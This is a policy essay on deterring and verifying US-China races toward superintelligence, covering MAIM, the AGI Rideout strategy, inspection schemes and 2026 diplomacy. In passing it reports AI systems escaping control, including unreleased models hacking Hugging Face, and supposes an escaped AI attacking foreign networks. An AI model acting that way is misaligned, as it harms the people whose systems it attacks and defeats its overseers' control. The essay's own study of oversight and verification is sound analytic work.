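MAIM works only if a state notices its rival's dash for superintelligence in time, and the record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that outsiders could easily miss a dash that uses existing chips. Some strategists have therefore looked for ways to keep the peace even if nobody notices a dash. Their plans still require a state to see some things, but often things that are easier to see than a rival's research.

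### Riding out a surprise

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, instead of launching missiles at the first warning. A government can do this only if enough of its weapons would survive. The ability to strike back after an attack, known as a secure second strike, makes attacking first suicidal. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that a secure second strike is the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence.

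The United States had to build this ability. In the 1950s its bombers were based at a few airfields, where a surprise attack might have destroyed most of them. From the early 1960s it put missiles in submarines and concrete silos, so its arsenal depended less on early warning. In November 1979, American warning computers mistakenly displayed a simulated Soviet attack as real. Officers checked the satellites and radars, saw no missiles and stood down. A government that expected to lose its whole arsenal would have found it much harder to wait for that check.

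In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), who work at RAND and write for the US government, propose a strategy for AI based on the developments that steadied the Cold War. They argue that the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is driving an all-out race that endangers the United States. They want the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave its future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

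According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous and largely sympathetic blog critique, Frelinger and Mueller object that a sprint to AGI relies on too many assumptions. The United States has to reach AGI first, rivals have to hold off from attacking while it tries, the benefits have to come quickly, those benefits have to last, and the disruption at home has to stay manageable. If each of the five assumptions had an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five were right would be only 33 per cent.

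Frelinger and Mueller recommend making American AI harder to cripple, for instance by hardening data centres, spreading them out, keeping spare capacity and protecting key staff. They also recommend developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. According to the blog critique, they would create a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military uses and a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up the countermeasures.

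Both kinds of preparation raise the bar for attacking in the earlier worked example. If an attack succeeds with probability *q*, a watching state attacks when the probability of a dash is

*p* > *K*/(*q* × *L*)

where *K* is again the cost of attacking and *L* the loss from a successful dash. Hardening by the rival lowers *q*, and countermeasures of the state's own lower *L*. Halving either one doubles the bar from 20 to 40 per cent, and halving both raises it to 80, where a state whose initial suspicion was 30 per cent wouldn't attack even after an alarm from a good intelligence service. A false alarm would therefore do much less harm.

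Countermeasures also make a dash less rewarding. In the earlier example, a state with a poor intelligence service needed a penalty worth 3.5 times the prize to deter its rival. If countermeasures cut the prize to a tenth of its value, a penalty worth about a third of the original prize would be enough.

If the United States alone prepared in these ways, the bar would rise to 40 per cent for both countries, but for different reasons. Washington would have less to fear from a Chinese dash it missed, while Beijing would be just as afraid of an American one and less able to stop it. Beijing might therefore race harder, or strike before the Americans finished their defences. Both countries would be safer if Chinese AI were also hard to attack. Some American strategists reached the same conclusion about Soviet missiles during the Cold War, but it would be difficult to persuade Congress that fortified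 Chinese data centres were good for the United States.

### What the strategy still requires a state to see

Frelinger and Mueller reject MAIM partly because they doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI. *Analytical Evaluation Report* points out that this contradicts their own plan, which would rely on an intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI early enough to counter them.

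The contradiction is smaller than it looks, at least for weapons that have to be manufactured. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm would need factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army could use it. Satellites can photograph factories and test ranges. Cyberweapons need neither, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons in ordinary-looking plants for about fifteen years. An intelligence centre would therefore be most useful against drones and missiles and least useful against the weapons that a software-only loop could produce soonest. For those, a government would have to rely on measures that work even if it doesn't know what is coming, such as secure networks, offline backups and spare capacity for making vaccines.

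Mistakes also do less harm under the Rideout strategy than under MAIM. A false alarm leads a government to waste money on an unnecessary countermeasure, whereas under MAIM it could lead the government to attack an innocent laboratory. If the government fails to detect a new weapon, the country is exposed until it can develop a countermeasure.

How long that takes matters a great deal. The blog critique's strongest objection is that if AI improved itself fast enough, riding out the change might only postpone defeat. In the growth model's fastest loop, software became a thousand times better in about 80 days, which is faster than any procurement agency works. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy can survive such a loop only if turning better software into usable weapons stays slow, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect superhuman scientists to speed that up. Nobody has good evidence yet on whether it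 would stay slow.

The critique also doubts Frelinger and Mueller's suggestion that the strategy would be cheap, since private companies own most of the data centres and would lose efficiency by keeping spare capacity. Spreading out chips could still give substantial protection. If a developer divided its chips evenly among ten sites and an attacker destroyed three, better software would make up for the loss in about ten weeks, assuming software kept improving at its recent pace of one doubling every 141 days.

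In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) gives a reason to pay for resilience even if nobody ever attacks. He draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex technological systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. Countries that handle AI accidents well could then overtake the early leader. Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points a year to the leader's economic growth but accidents subtract 4, while a better-prepared follower gains 8 and loses 1. If the two economies started at the same size, the follower's would be about 10 per cent larger after ten years. This plan requires almost no knowledge of the rival, but it assumes that the leader's advantage doesn't keep growing.

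### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

Karl Mueller, Frelinger's co-author, had already sorted the wider range of ways to avert a preventive attack into three groups in his September 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Each group requires a different kind of sight.

| Approach | What must be visible | If somebody sees wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | The defender's own weak points | The attacker uses a gap that the defender missed |
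| Threaten and respond | Who carried out an attack | The attacker goes unpunished, or an innocent country suffers |
| Reassure and reward | The defender's restraint, to its rival | The rival attacks out of a fear it didn't need to have |

Protection includes active defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. Mueller notes that most of it is unconditional, so a potential attacker can take it into account without believing any promise or threat. But the defender pays most of the cost up front, and an attacker can attack whichever point remains weak. Protection also does little to discourage very cheap attacks. Mueller also counts attacks on the other side's offensive forces as protection, though between the United States and China such attacks could start the war they were meant to prevent.

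Retaliation requires less spending in advance because both countries already have powerful armed forces. Threatening only the attacker's own AI projects probably wouldn't be enough, since a country that was losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker projects to ruin the leader's. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. The defender would have to threaten something more valuable, and the attacker might doubt that the defender would follow through. Nuclear weapons probably discourage large strikes on data centres, but nobody would expect a nuclear response to sufficiently minor sabotage. An attacker that expected to stay anonymous would have even less reason to fear retaliation.

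Reassurance makes the status quo easier to accept. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which found its situation unbearable and chose a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they were about to lose the AI race decisively. The United States could offer joint research, exchanges of technology or more openness about its plans. He warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe actions over words. He thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. A steady supply of advanced chips would fit this better than a single large gift.

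China may also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. Sabotage would then destroy the research they hoped to copy. Washington could discover a Chinese spy in a laboratory and fear an attack, even though Beijing wanted the project to succeed.

### Hiding a project or leaving it exposed

Mueller writes that "one cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Frelinger and Mueller lean towards protection, while MAIM depends on projects that rivals can see and damage. Mueller cites Hendrycks and colleagues for the idea of deliberately leaving American AI open to attack so that other countries need not fear it. He doubts this would be easy, because the American industry is large, has a lot of redundancy and belongs mostly to private firms. Cold War governments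 didn't face the same choice, because the physics of missile defence left them little alternative to being vulnerable.

Supporters of MAIM regard hardening as provocative in itself. Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as confirmation of hostile intent if the rival also refused to negotiate. Hardening can also create a deadline, because a state that sees its rival digging a bunker knows that an attack will be harder once the bunker is finished. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor before it was fueled, and President Trump threatened to bomb Iran's tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain while their purpose was still uncertain.

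A fortified data centre looks less alarming when countries that are not making a dash also build them. Suppose a watching state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is making a dash, and that 90 per cent of countries making one harden their data centres. If only 10 per cent of other countries harden theirs, seeing new fortifications raises the estimate to 79 per cent. If 60 per cent do, it rises only to 39 per cent. Governments that want to protect AI without alarming their rivals would therefore do well to start making protection routine before a crisis.

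A state can also harden a data centre without hiding it. It could publish the site's location and purpose while surrounding it with air defences and keeping copies of the model weights elsewhere. Rivals could still see most of what they saw before, although they would also know where to strike. Concealment conflicts with MAIM much more seriously than hardening does, because it makes attacks harder and misunderstandings more likely.

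### A promise not to attack

Michael Mazarr's plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines protection with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also gather as much intelligence as possible, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its whole society for disruption. Mazarr considers this preparation the most important part. He wants any attacker to expect retaliation, as in the Cold War.

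His case rests on a prediction that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and reach some fields long before others. He thinks biology and strategic decisions, for example, involve too much chance and complexity for intelligence alone to master quickly, and new discoveries take time to test and manufacture. There would then be no single moment when one country gained control over the other, so neither would have a good time to strike. Mazarr worries more about a growing series of smaller disasters caused by criminals or by AI systems that escape control. The hack of Hugging Face by unreleased models fits that description.

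But in the growth model's 270-day loop, no single doubling looks like a grab for dominance, yet ten of them make the software a thousand times better. If weapons improved at anything like that pace, Mazarr's gradual transition could still leave one side far ahead within a year. His plan to stay even also depends on knowing roughly how far the rival has got. A government that underestimates its rival could fall behind, and one that overestimates it could speed up and frighten the other side into doing the same.

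A promise not to attack is easier to check than a promise not to race, because a bombed data centre is obvious. Quiet tampering is harder to confirm, since a laboratory might suspect sabotage when its own code caused a training run to fail. Mazarr therefore wants governments to get better at tracing attacks, and Mueller considers this ability desirable under every strategy. Better tracing would help clear innocent countries as well as identify guilty ones.

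Some proposals for restraint would limit AI development itself. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and favors a mutual deal instead. Either agreement would again require each country to see inside its rival's laboratories, because the rival could break the agreement with a software-only loop.

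### Whether a faster race would be safer

In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for a faster race because it would shorten the ambiguous period before AGI. She builds on the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea that steps one state takes for its own safety can frighten others, especially when outsiders can't tell defence from offence. She writes that the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962 and went through repeated crises, including Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also thinks AGI could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

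Kreps assumes moderate openness, in which governments and competing companies can follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. If poor visibility into rivals' progress created a 0.5 per cent chance of a mistaken attack in each month of a race, the chance of at least one over ten years would be 45 per cent. In a two-year race, it would be 11 per cent, which supports her argument. But each month of a fast race brings a larger shift in power and leaves less time to check an alarm. If that made each month five times as dangerous, the chance would return to about 45 per cent.

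If governments could see well enough to cut the monthly chance to 0.1 per cent, a ten-year race would carry a risk of only 11 per cent, and a two-year race about 2 per cent. So openness helps as much as speed in this example. A software-only loop is fast but invisible, which removes the openness that Kreps relies on. The tools she suggests for monitoring rivals, such as tracking compute and energy use, would reveal little about such a loop.

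In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is dangerous because companies and countries that race will cut corners on safety. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. If Brundage is closer to right, the fast race is already under way, and governments have more to gain from making it visible than from speeding it up.

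### Whether missing a dash would be fatal

A government that fails to notice a rival's rush to build advanced AI may still be able to defend itself. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that even a much stronger country can't safely invade one that could destroy its cities. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it from invasion even though it has a tiny economy, less than half as many people as South Korea, and thousands fewer warheads than the United States.

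He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore resist a stronger opponent. A country that suddenly discovered its rival had superintelligence could still bid by accepting more risk.

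To escape this, the leading country would have to destroy its rival's whole arsenal at once or stop almost every warhead. Fearon thinks neither is likely. Destroying the arsenal would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps. The weaker country could respond to a nearly perfect missile defence by using missiles that change course at random, or by smuggling small bombs into the leading country in advance. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly out of concern about American missile defences.

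Fearon admits that his argument would fail against an AI that could control people's minds. Countries without nuclear weapons also lack the protection of nuclear deterrence, and a leader in AI might still seize territory that its rival didn't consider vital. New weapons could also set off an arms race, or tempt both sides to strike first in a crisis. He worries most about terrorists and other small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

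On this view, a nuclear power needs to know whether its own forces would survive, including whether a rival could track its submarines or break into its communications. It can test some of this by having its own navy and hackers try. If it is too optimistic, it could lose its deterrent without realising, and if it is too pessimistic, it will buy submarines it doesn't need and perhaps make its rival nervous.

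Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe. Delaney puts the chance that Chinese leaders expect ruin at 70 per cent. If they accepted Fearon's argument and that chance fell to 20 per cent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM would slow American AI would drop from about 25 per cent to about 7 per cent, even if the technology's capabilities stayed the same. Participants in the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues reported were also divided over the advantage of being first.

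Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. He concedes that the US government has little influence over such claims compared with companies that want to attract investors. Chinese officials can read what those companies say and have no reason to think it is meant only for investors. Fearon's argument might still persuade a government whose own tests showed that its nuclear forces would survive.

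## Agreed inspection as a substitute for spying

Under most of the plans described so far, a government has to work out a rival's progress in AI from outside. Two governments could instead agree to let each other's inspectors in. With these agreed checks, known as verification, the watching state would miss fewer dashes ahead, and a rival that was holding back could prove it.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which they compare to the Open Skies Treaty. Members of that treaty flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites, though the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Overflights work well for missile bases, which are easy to recognise from the air, but an aircraft over a data centre would photograph the same roof and cooling units that satellites already show.

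Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to know where every advanced chip is. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. An update to a chip's built-in software could make it report its location. Cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that declared chips were still in place, and officials would check that chips reported as scrapped were out of service. These measures are designed mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states, but rivals could use the same records to count each other's hardware.

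Hendrycks and colleagues' most ambitious idea, which they call "speculative but increasingly plausible", is an AI inspector. It would read a laboratory's code and commands on site and report only whether the laboratory was building dangerous new models. A human inspector can't do this as safely, because people remember what they read.

### What an inspector would have to establish

An inspector who knew the number and location of every chip could still miss a software-only loop without also knowing what the chips were computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into four tasks, applied below to such a loop.

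1. Find any hidden chips. Otherwise the developer could run the loop at a site it hadn't declared.
2. Account for the computing at declared sites. The inspector adds up how much computing the declared jobs needed and compares it with an estimate of how much the chips did, based for example on their power consumption. If the estimate could be wrong by 10 per cent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000.
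3. Check that the declared jobs are real. The inspector picks some at random and reruns them on trusted machines to see whether they give the declared results.
4. Decide whether the declared jobs add up to a loop.

A cheat will choose whichever task the inspector does worst, so the whole system is only about as good as its weakest part.

Rerunning randomly chosen jobs would make it hard for a company to lie about a loop, because a loop uses so much of its hardware. If the company gave false descriptions of half its jobs, five reruns would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one. If it falsely described only one job in twenty, sixty reruns would have a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that a rerun always reveals a false description, which is optimistic, because models can give slightly different answers each time they run and a company might design a job to pass the test.

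The fourth task is much harder, because a company could describe every job truthfully and still be running a loop. A model uses chips in much the same way whether it is writing code for a customer or for its own successor. To tell the difference, the inspector would have to read the instructions and the results, and find out whether the results went into the developer's next model. Almost any rule would also allow some AI research, so governments would need to agree on how much of it AI may do. They could, for example, cap the share of a company's chips that run experiments designed by AI. Baker and colleagues leave the writing of such rules to others and call it an unsolved problem.

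### Which checks exist

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of doing all four tasks, three that rely on technology and three that rely on people. The table adds cameras, resident inspectors and Hendrycks and colleagues' AI inspector, and shows how developed each method was in 2025.

| Check | State of development | What it could reveal about a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Governments already use them | Whatever staff know and are willing to tell |
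| Resident inspectors and sealed cameras | Routine at nuclear sites | Whether declared chips are present and running |
| Security features inside chips | On sale, but probably possible to hack | Which programs the chips ran |
| Power meters and other sensors | The meters exist, but reliable ways to interpret them don't | Whether the declared jobs account for all the computing |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Engineers would have to build or adapt them | Whether the chips ran only the declared jobs |
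| An AI inspector that gives only a verdict | An idea | Whether the work breaks the rules |

The security features are the technical checks closest to real use. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Testing with a willing company is much easier than inspecting a rival state that wants to cheat, and Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get around the technical checks until researchers have made a lot more progress.

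The checks that rely on people need the least preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A software-only loop needs fewer people as it goes on, so it would weaken the checks that governments could use soonest.

Inspectors would also need a procedure for unclear results. Baker and colleagues suggest that they ask for an explanation first, then investigate further, and only later demand that the company pause its chips. MAIM also escalates in steps, but the early steps of an inspection produce better evidence, while sabotage mostly causes damage.

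### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed attempt to write such checks into an agreement comes from MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is 100 times that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only pre-approved techniques.

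The coalition would also move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. Inspectors would be there continuously, using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning declared jobs. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and that the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This may be the draft's strongest rule, because an inspector can easily check that a machine is off.

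The training limits alone wouldn't stop a loop. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so 100,000 of them could complete about 860 runs of that size every day, each just under the level that requires approval. A loop consists largely of experiments like these, so the draft also has to restrict research.

A proposed agreement would ban or control work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish those who broke them. The United States and China would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they worked, and place auditors inside organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned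 research. Governments could also offer whistleblowers asylum and money.

Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because it would involve few people. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and cite a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical. They also point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

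But the number of researchers is a poor guide once AI does the research. Interviewers could not learn what millions of automated researchers were working on, and a few employees might be enough to direct them. The auditors would be more useful because they could watch what people told the AI to do.

Scher and colleagues admit that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because it wasn't clear that existing models could speed up AI research much. A year later, AI was doing a substantial share of Anthropic's research with little supervision. Scher and colleagues had warned that the checks would get harder, and might become impossible, the longer governments waited.

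Better algorithms also make hidden projects harder to find, because they reduce the number of chips a project needs. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect trouble below 100. If software keeps improving about sixfold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today will need 100 in about two and a half years. In the growth model's 270-day loop, the same drop would take about seven months. The draft tries to prevent this algorithmic progress by stopping the research, so its chip controls depend on its research controls.

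A total ban makes the inspector's fourth task simpler. An inspector who finds AI systems improving training methods doesn't have to work out whether progress is accelerating, because the work is illegal at any speed. But the ban also stops all the harmless versions of that research, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such a ban.

Inspectors on site could also shorten a state's response time. The draft would allow the coalition to switch off chips remotely, and Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches. If inspectors reported every month and the two governments needed two weeks to judge a report and shut the chips down, a loop could run for about 45 days in the worst case. By then, the software in the growth model's 80-day loop would be about fourteen times better. The developer would keep the code, but the gain would be far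 short of the thousandfold gain that the loop would otherwise reach. The developer could refuse to cooperate or throw the inspectors out, but its rivals would then know at once that something was wrong.

### When inspection reveals too much

An inspection thorough enough to prove that a laboratory is obeying the rules may also expose what makes the laboratory valuable. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An agreement must give the inspecting state enough access to make catching cheating sufficiently likely, but not so much that the state would rather use what it learns than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both requirements, no agreement is possible.

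A made-up example shows how this could work in AI. Under the earlier formula, a watching state has to stop more than half of all dashes if the rival could lose as much as it could gain. Suppose its spies catch 30 per cent, and each extra 10 points from inspection lets inspectors copy one month of the rival's lead. The rival would then give up a little over two months. A country six months ahead might accept that, but a country two months ahead would lose its whole lead. If better methods halved what inspectors could copy, the rival would give up only about a month, and both countries might accept.

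Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible in their model if inspection doesn't endanger secrets, however tempting or quick cheating would be. By contrast, MAIM's threat fails when a dash is faster than the response. They reason that if inspectors detect cheating at once, the watching state is no worse off than without a deal, and both sides save the cost of an arms race until then. A very fast loop would therefore not rule out an agreement by itself. However, their model leaves out false alarms, which inspectors would sometimes raise if they had to judge whether ordinary research amounted to a loop.

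History gives the argument some support. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for broad limits on arms because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it didn't trust Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited the building of large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after 1991 because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iran similarly complained in 2026 that it could not admit inspectors while under threat of attack.

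According to Coe and Vaynman, the problem is worst when the restricted activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. A software-only loop has all of these features. Inspectors can weigh uranium without learning much about a country's tanks, but if they read an AI laboratory's experiments, they see the ideas that a rival would most like to steal.

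### The dead zone and a proposed cartel

*Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, studies how a technology's civilian uses affect agreements about it. In a later chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they conclude that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost the same, and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors would need access broad enough to expose too much. They reject the popular idea of an IAEA for AI because nuclear work takes place in separate facilities, where inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's economy or its army.

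The claim that openness "inevitably" does more harm than good is too strong. Whether it does depends on the devices Baker and colleagues describe. One proposal is a small group of computers that both governments have examined and guard together. A company could load its code and data onto them, but only a short result could come out.

A pass or fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. Even if the machine gave one every hour for a year, it would release fewer than 9,000 bits, about as much as a long paragraph of text. That is far too little to leak a frontier model's weights, which take up trillions of bits, but it might be enough to leak a research idea. Some of the best ideas fit in a paragraph, and an inspector who could choose the questions might slowly extract one. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the questions allowed in the tests, but engineers still have to build machines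 that both rival governments would trust.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a different kind of agreement, a cartel of the leading states and AI companies. Its members would make military AI easy to recognise, for example with digital watermarks, special hardware or separate networks, and would audit one another's compliance. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same standards to buy advanced military AI, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that export nuclear equipment, sets conditions for its customers. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to markets, and get help paying for compliance.

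The cartel could help a strategy like AGI Rideout, which relies on seeing a rival's new weapons early enough to counter them. It would do little to reveal a software-only loop, because a company that automates its own research isn't building a weapon and wouldn't have to label its computers as military. Vaynman and Volpe are less concerned about this because they expect commercial developers to make their breakthroughs public. That assumption looks weaker after reports in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their products.

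### Where diplomacy stands

US and Chinese diplomats have discussed AI for several years without agreeing to anything like inspection. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes their May 2024 meeting in Geneva as a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The two presidents agreed to a new government dialogue when Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

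During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, the two countries agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments' wording, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical and contains no commitment to inspections. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but it now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

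The incident channel could still prevent some mistakes. If an escaped AI system attacked Chinese networks, for instance, Washington could explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as deliberate. But each government would decide what to tell the other, and neither would have a reason to report its own dash.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that could restrict AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has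 explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if they explained it, the promise concerns how armies use AI and would not let either government see how the other's laboratories develop it.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, comes a little closer. The Next Web reported that it commits them to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic but not the United States or China. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the agreement has no inspectors to check compliance.

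None of these agreements lets one state see another's AI research. Outsiders get their deepest access to frontier laboratories through private arrangements. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access much like its own employees'. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

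These evaluators can attempt the inspector's fourth task, deciding whether the work amounts to a loop, because they can talk to staff and see internal records. METR's October study of Anthropic showed how hard that judgement is, but also that evaluators can protect secrets by publishing their conclusions without the most sensitive evidence.

A Chinese official reading the report would still have to trust both an American nonprofit and an American company's decisions about what to leave out. Governments could make such reports more convincing by choosing the evaluators together, or by letting each side nominate some of them. If a leading Chinese developer admitted evaluators on the same terms, each government could at least compare the evaluators' published findings with what its own spies had reported.
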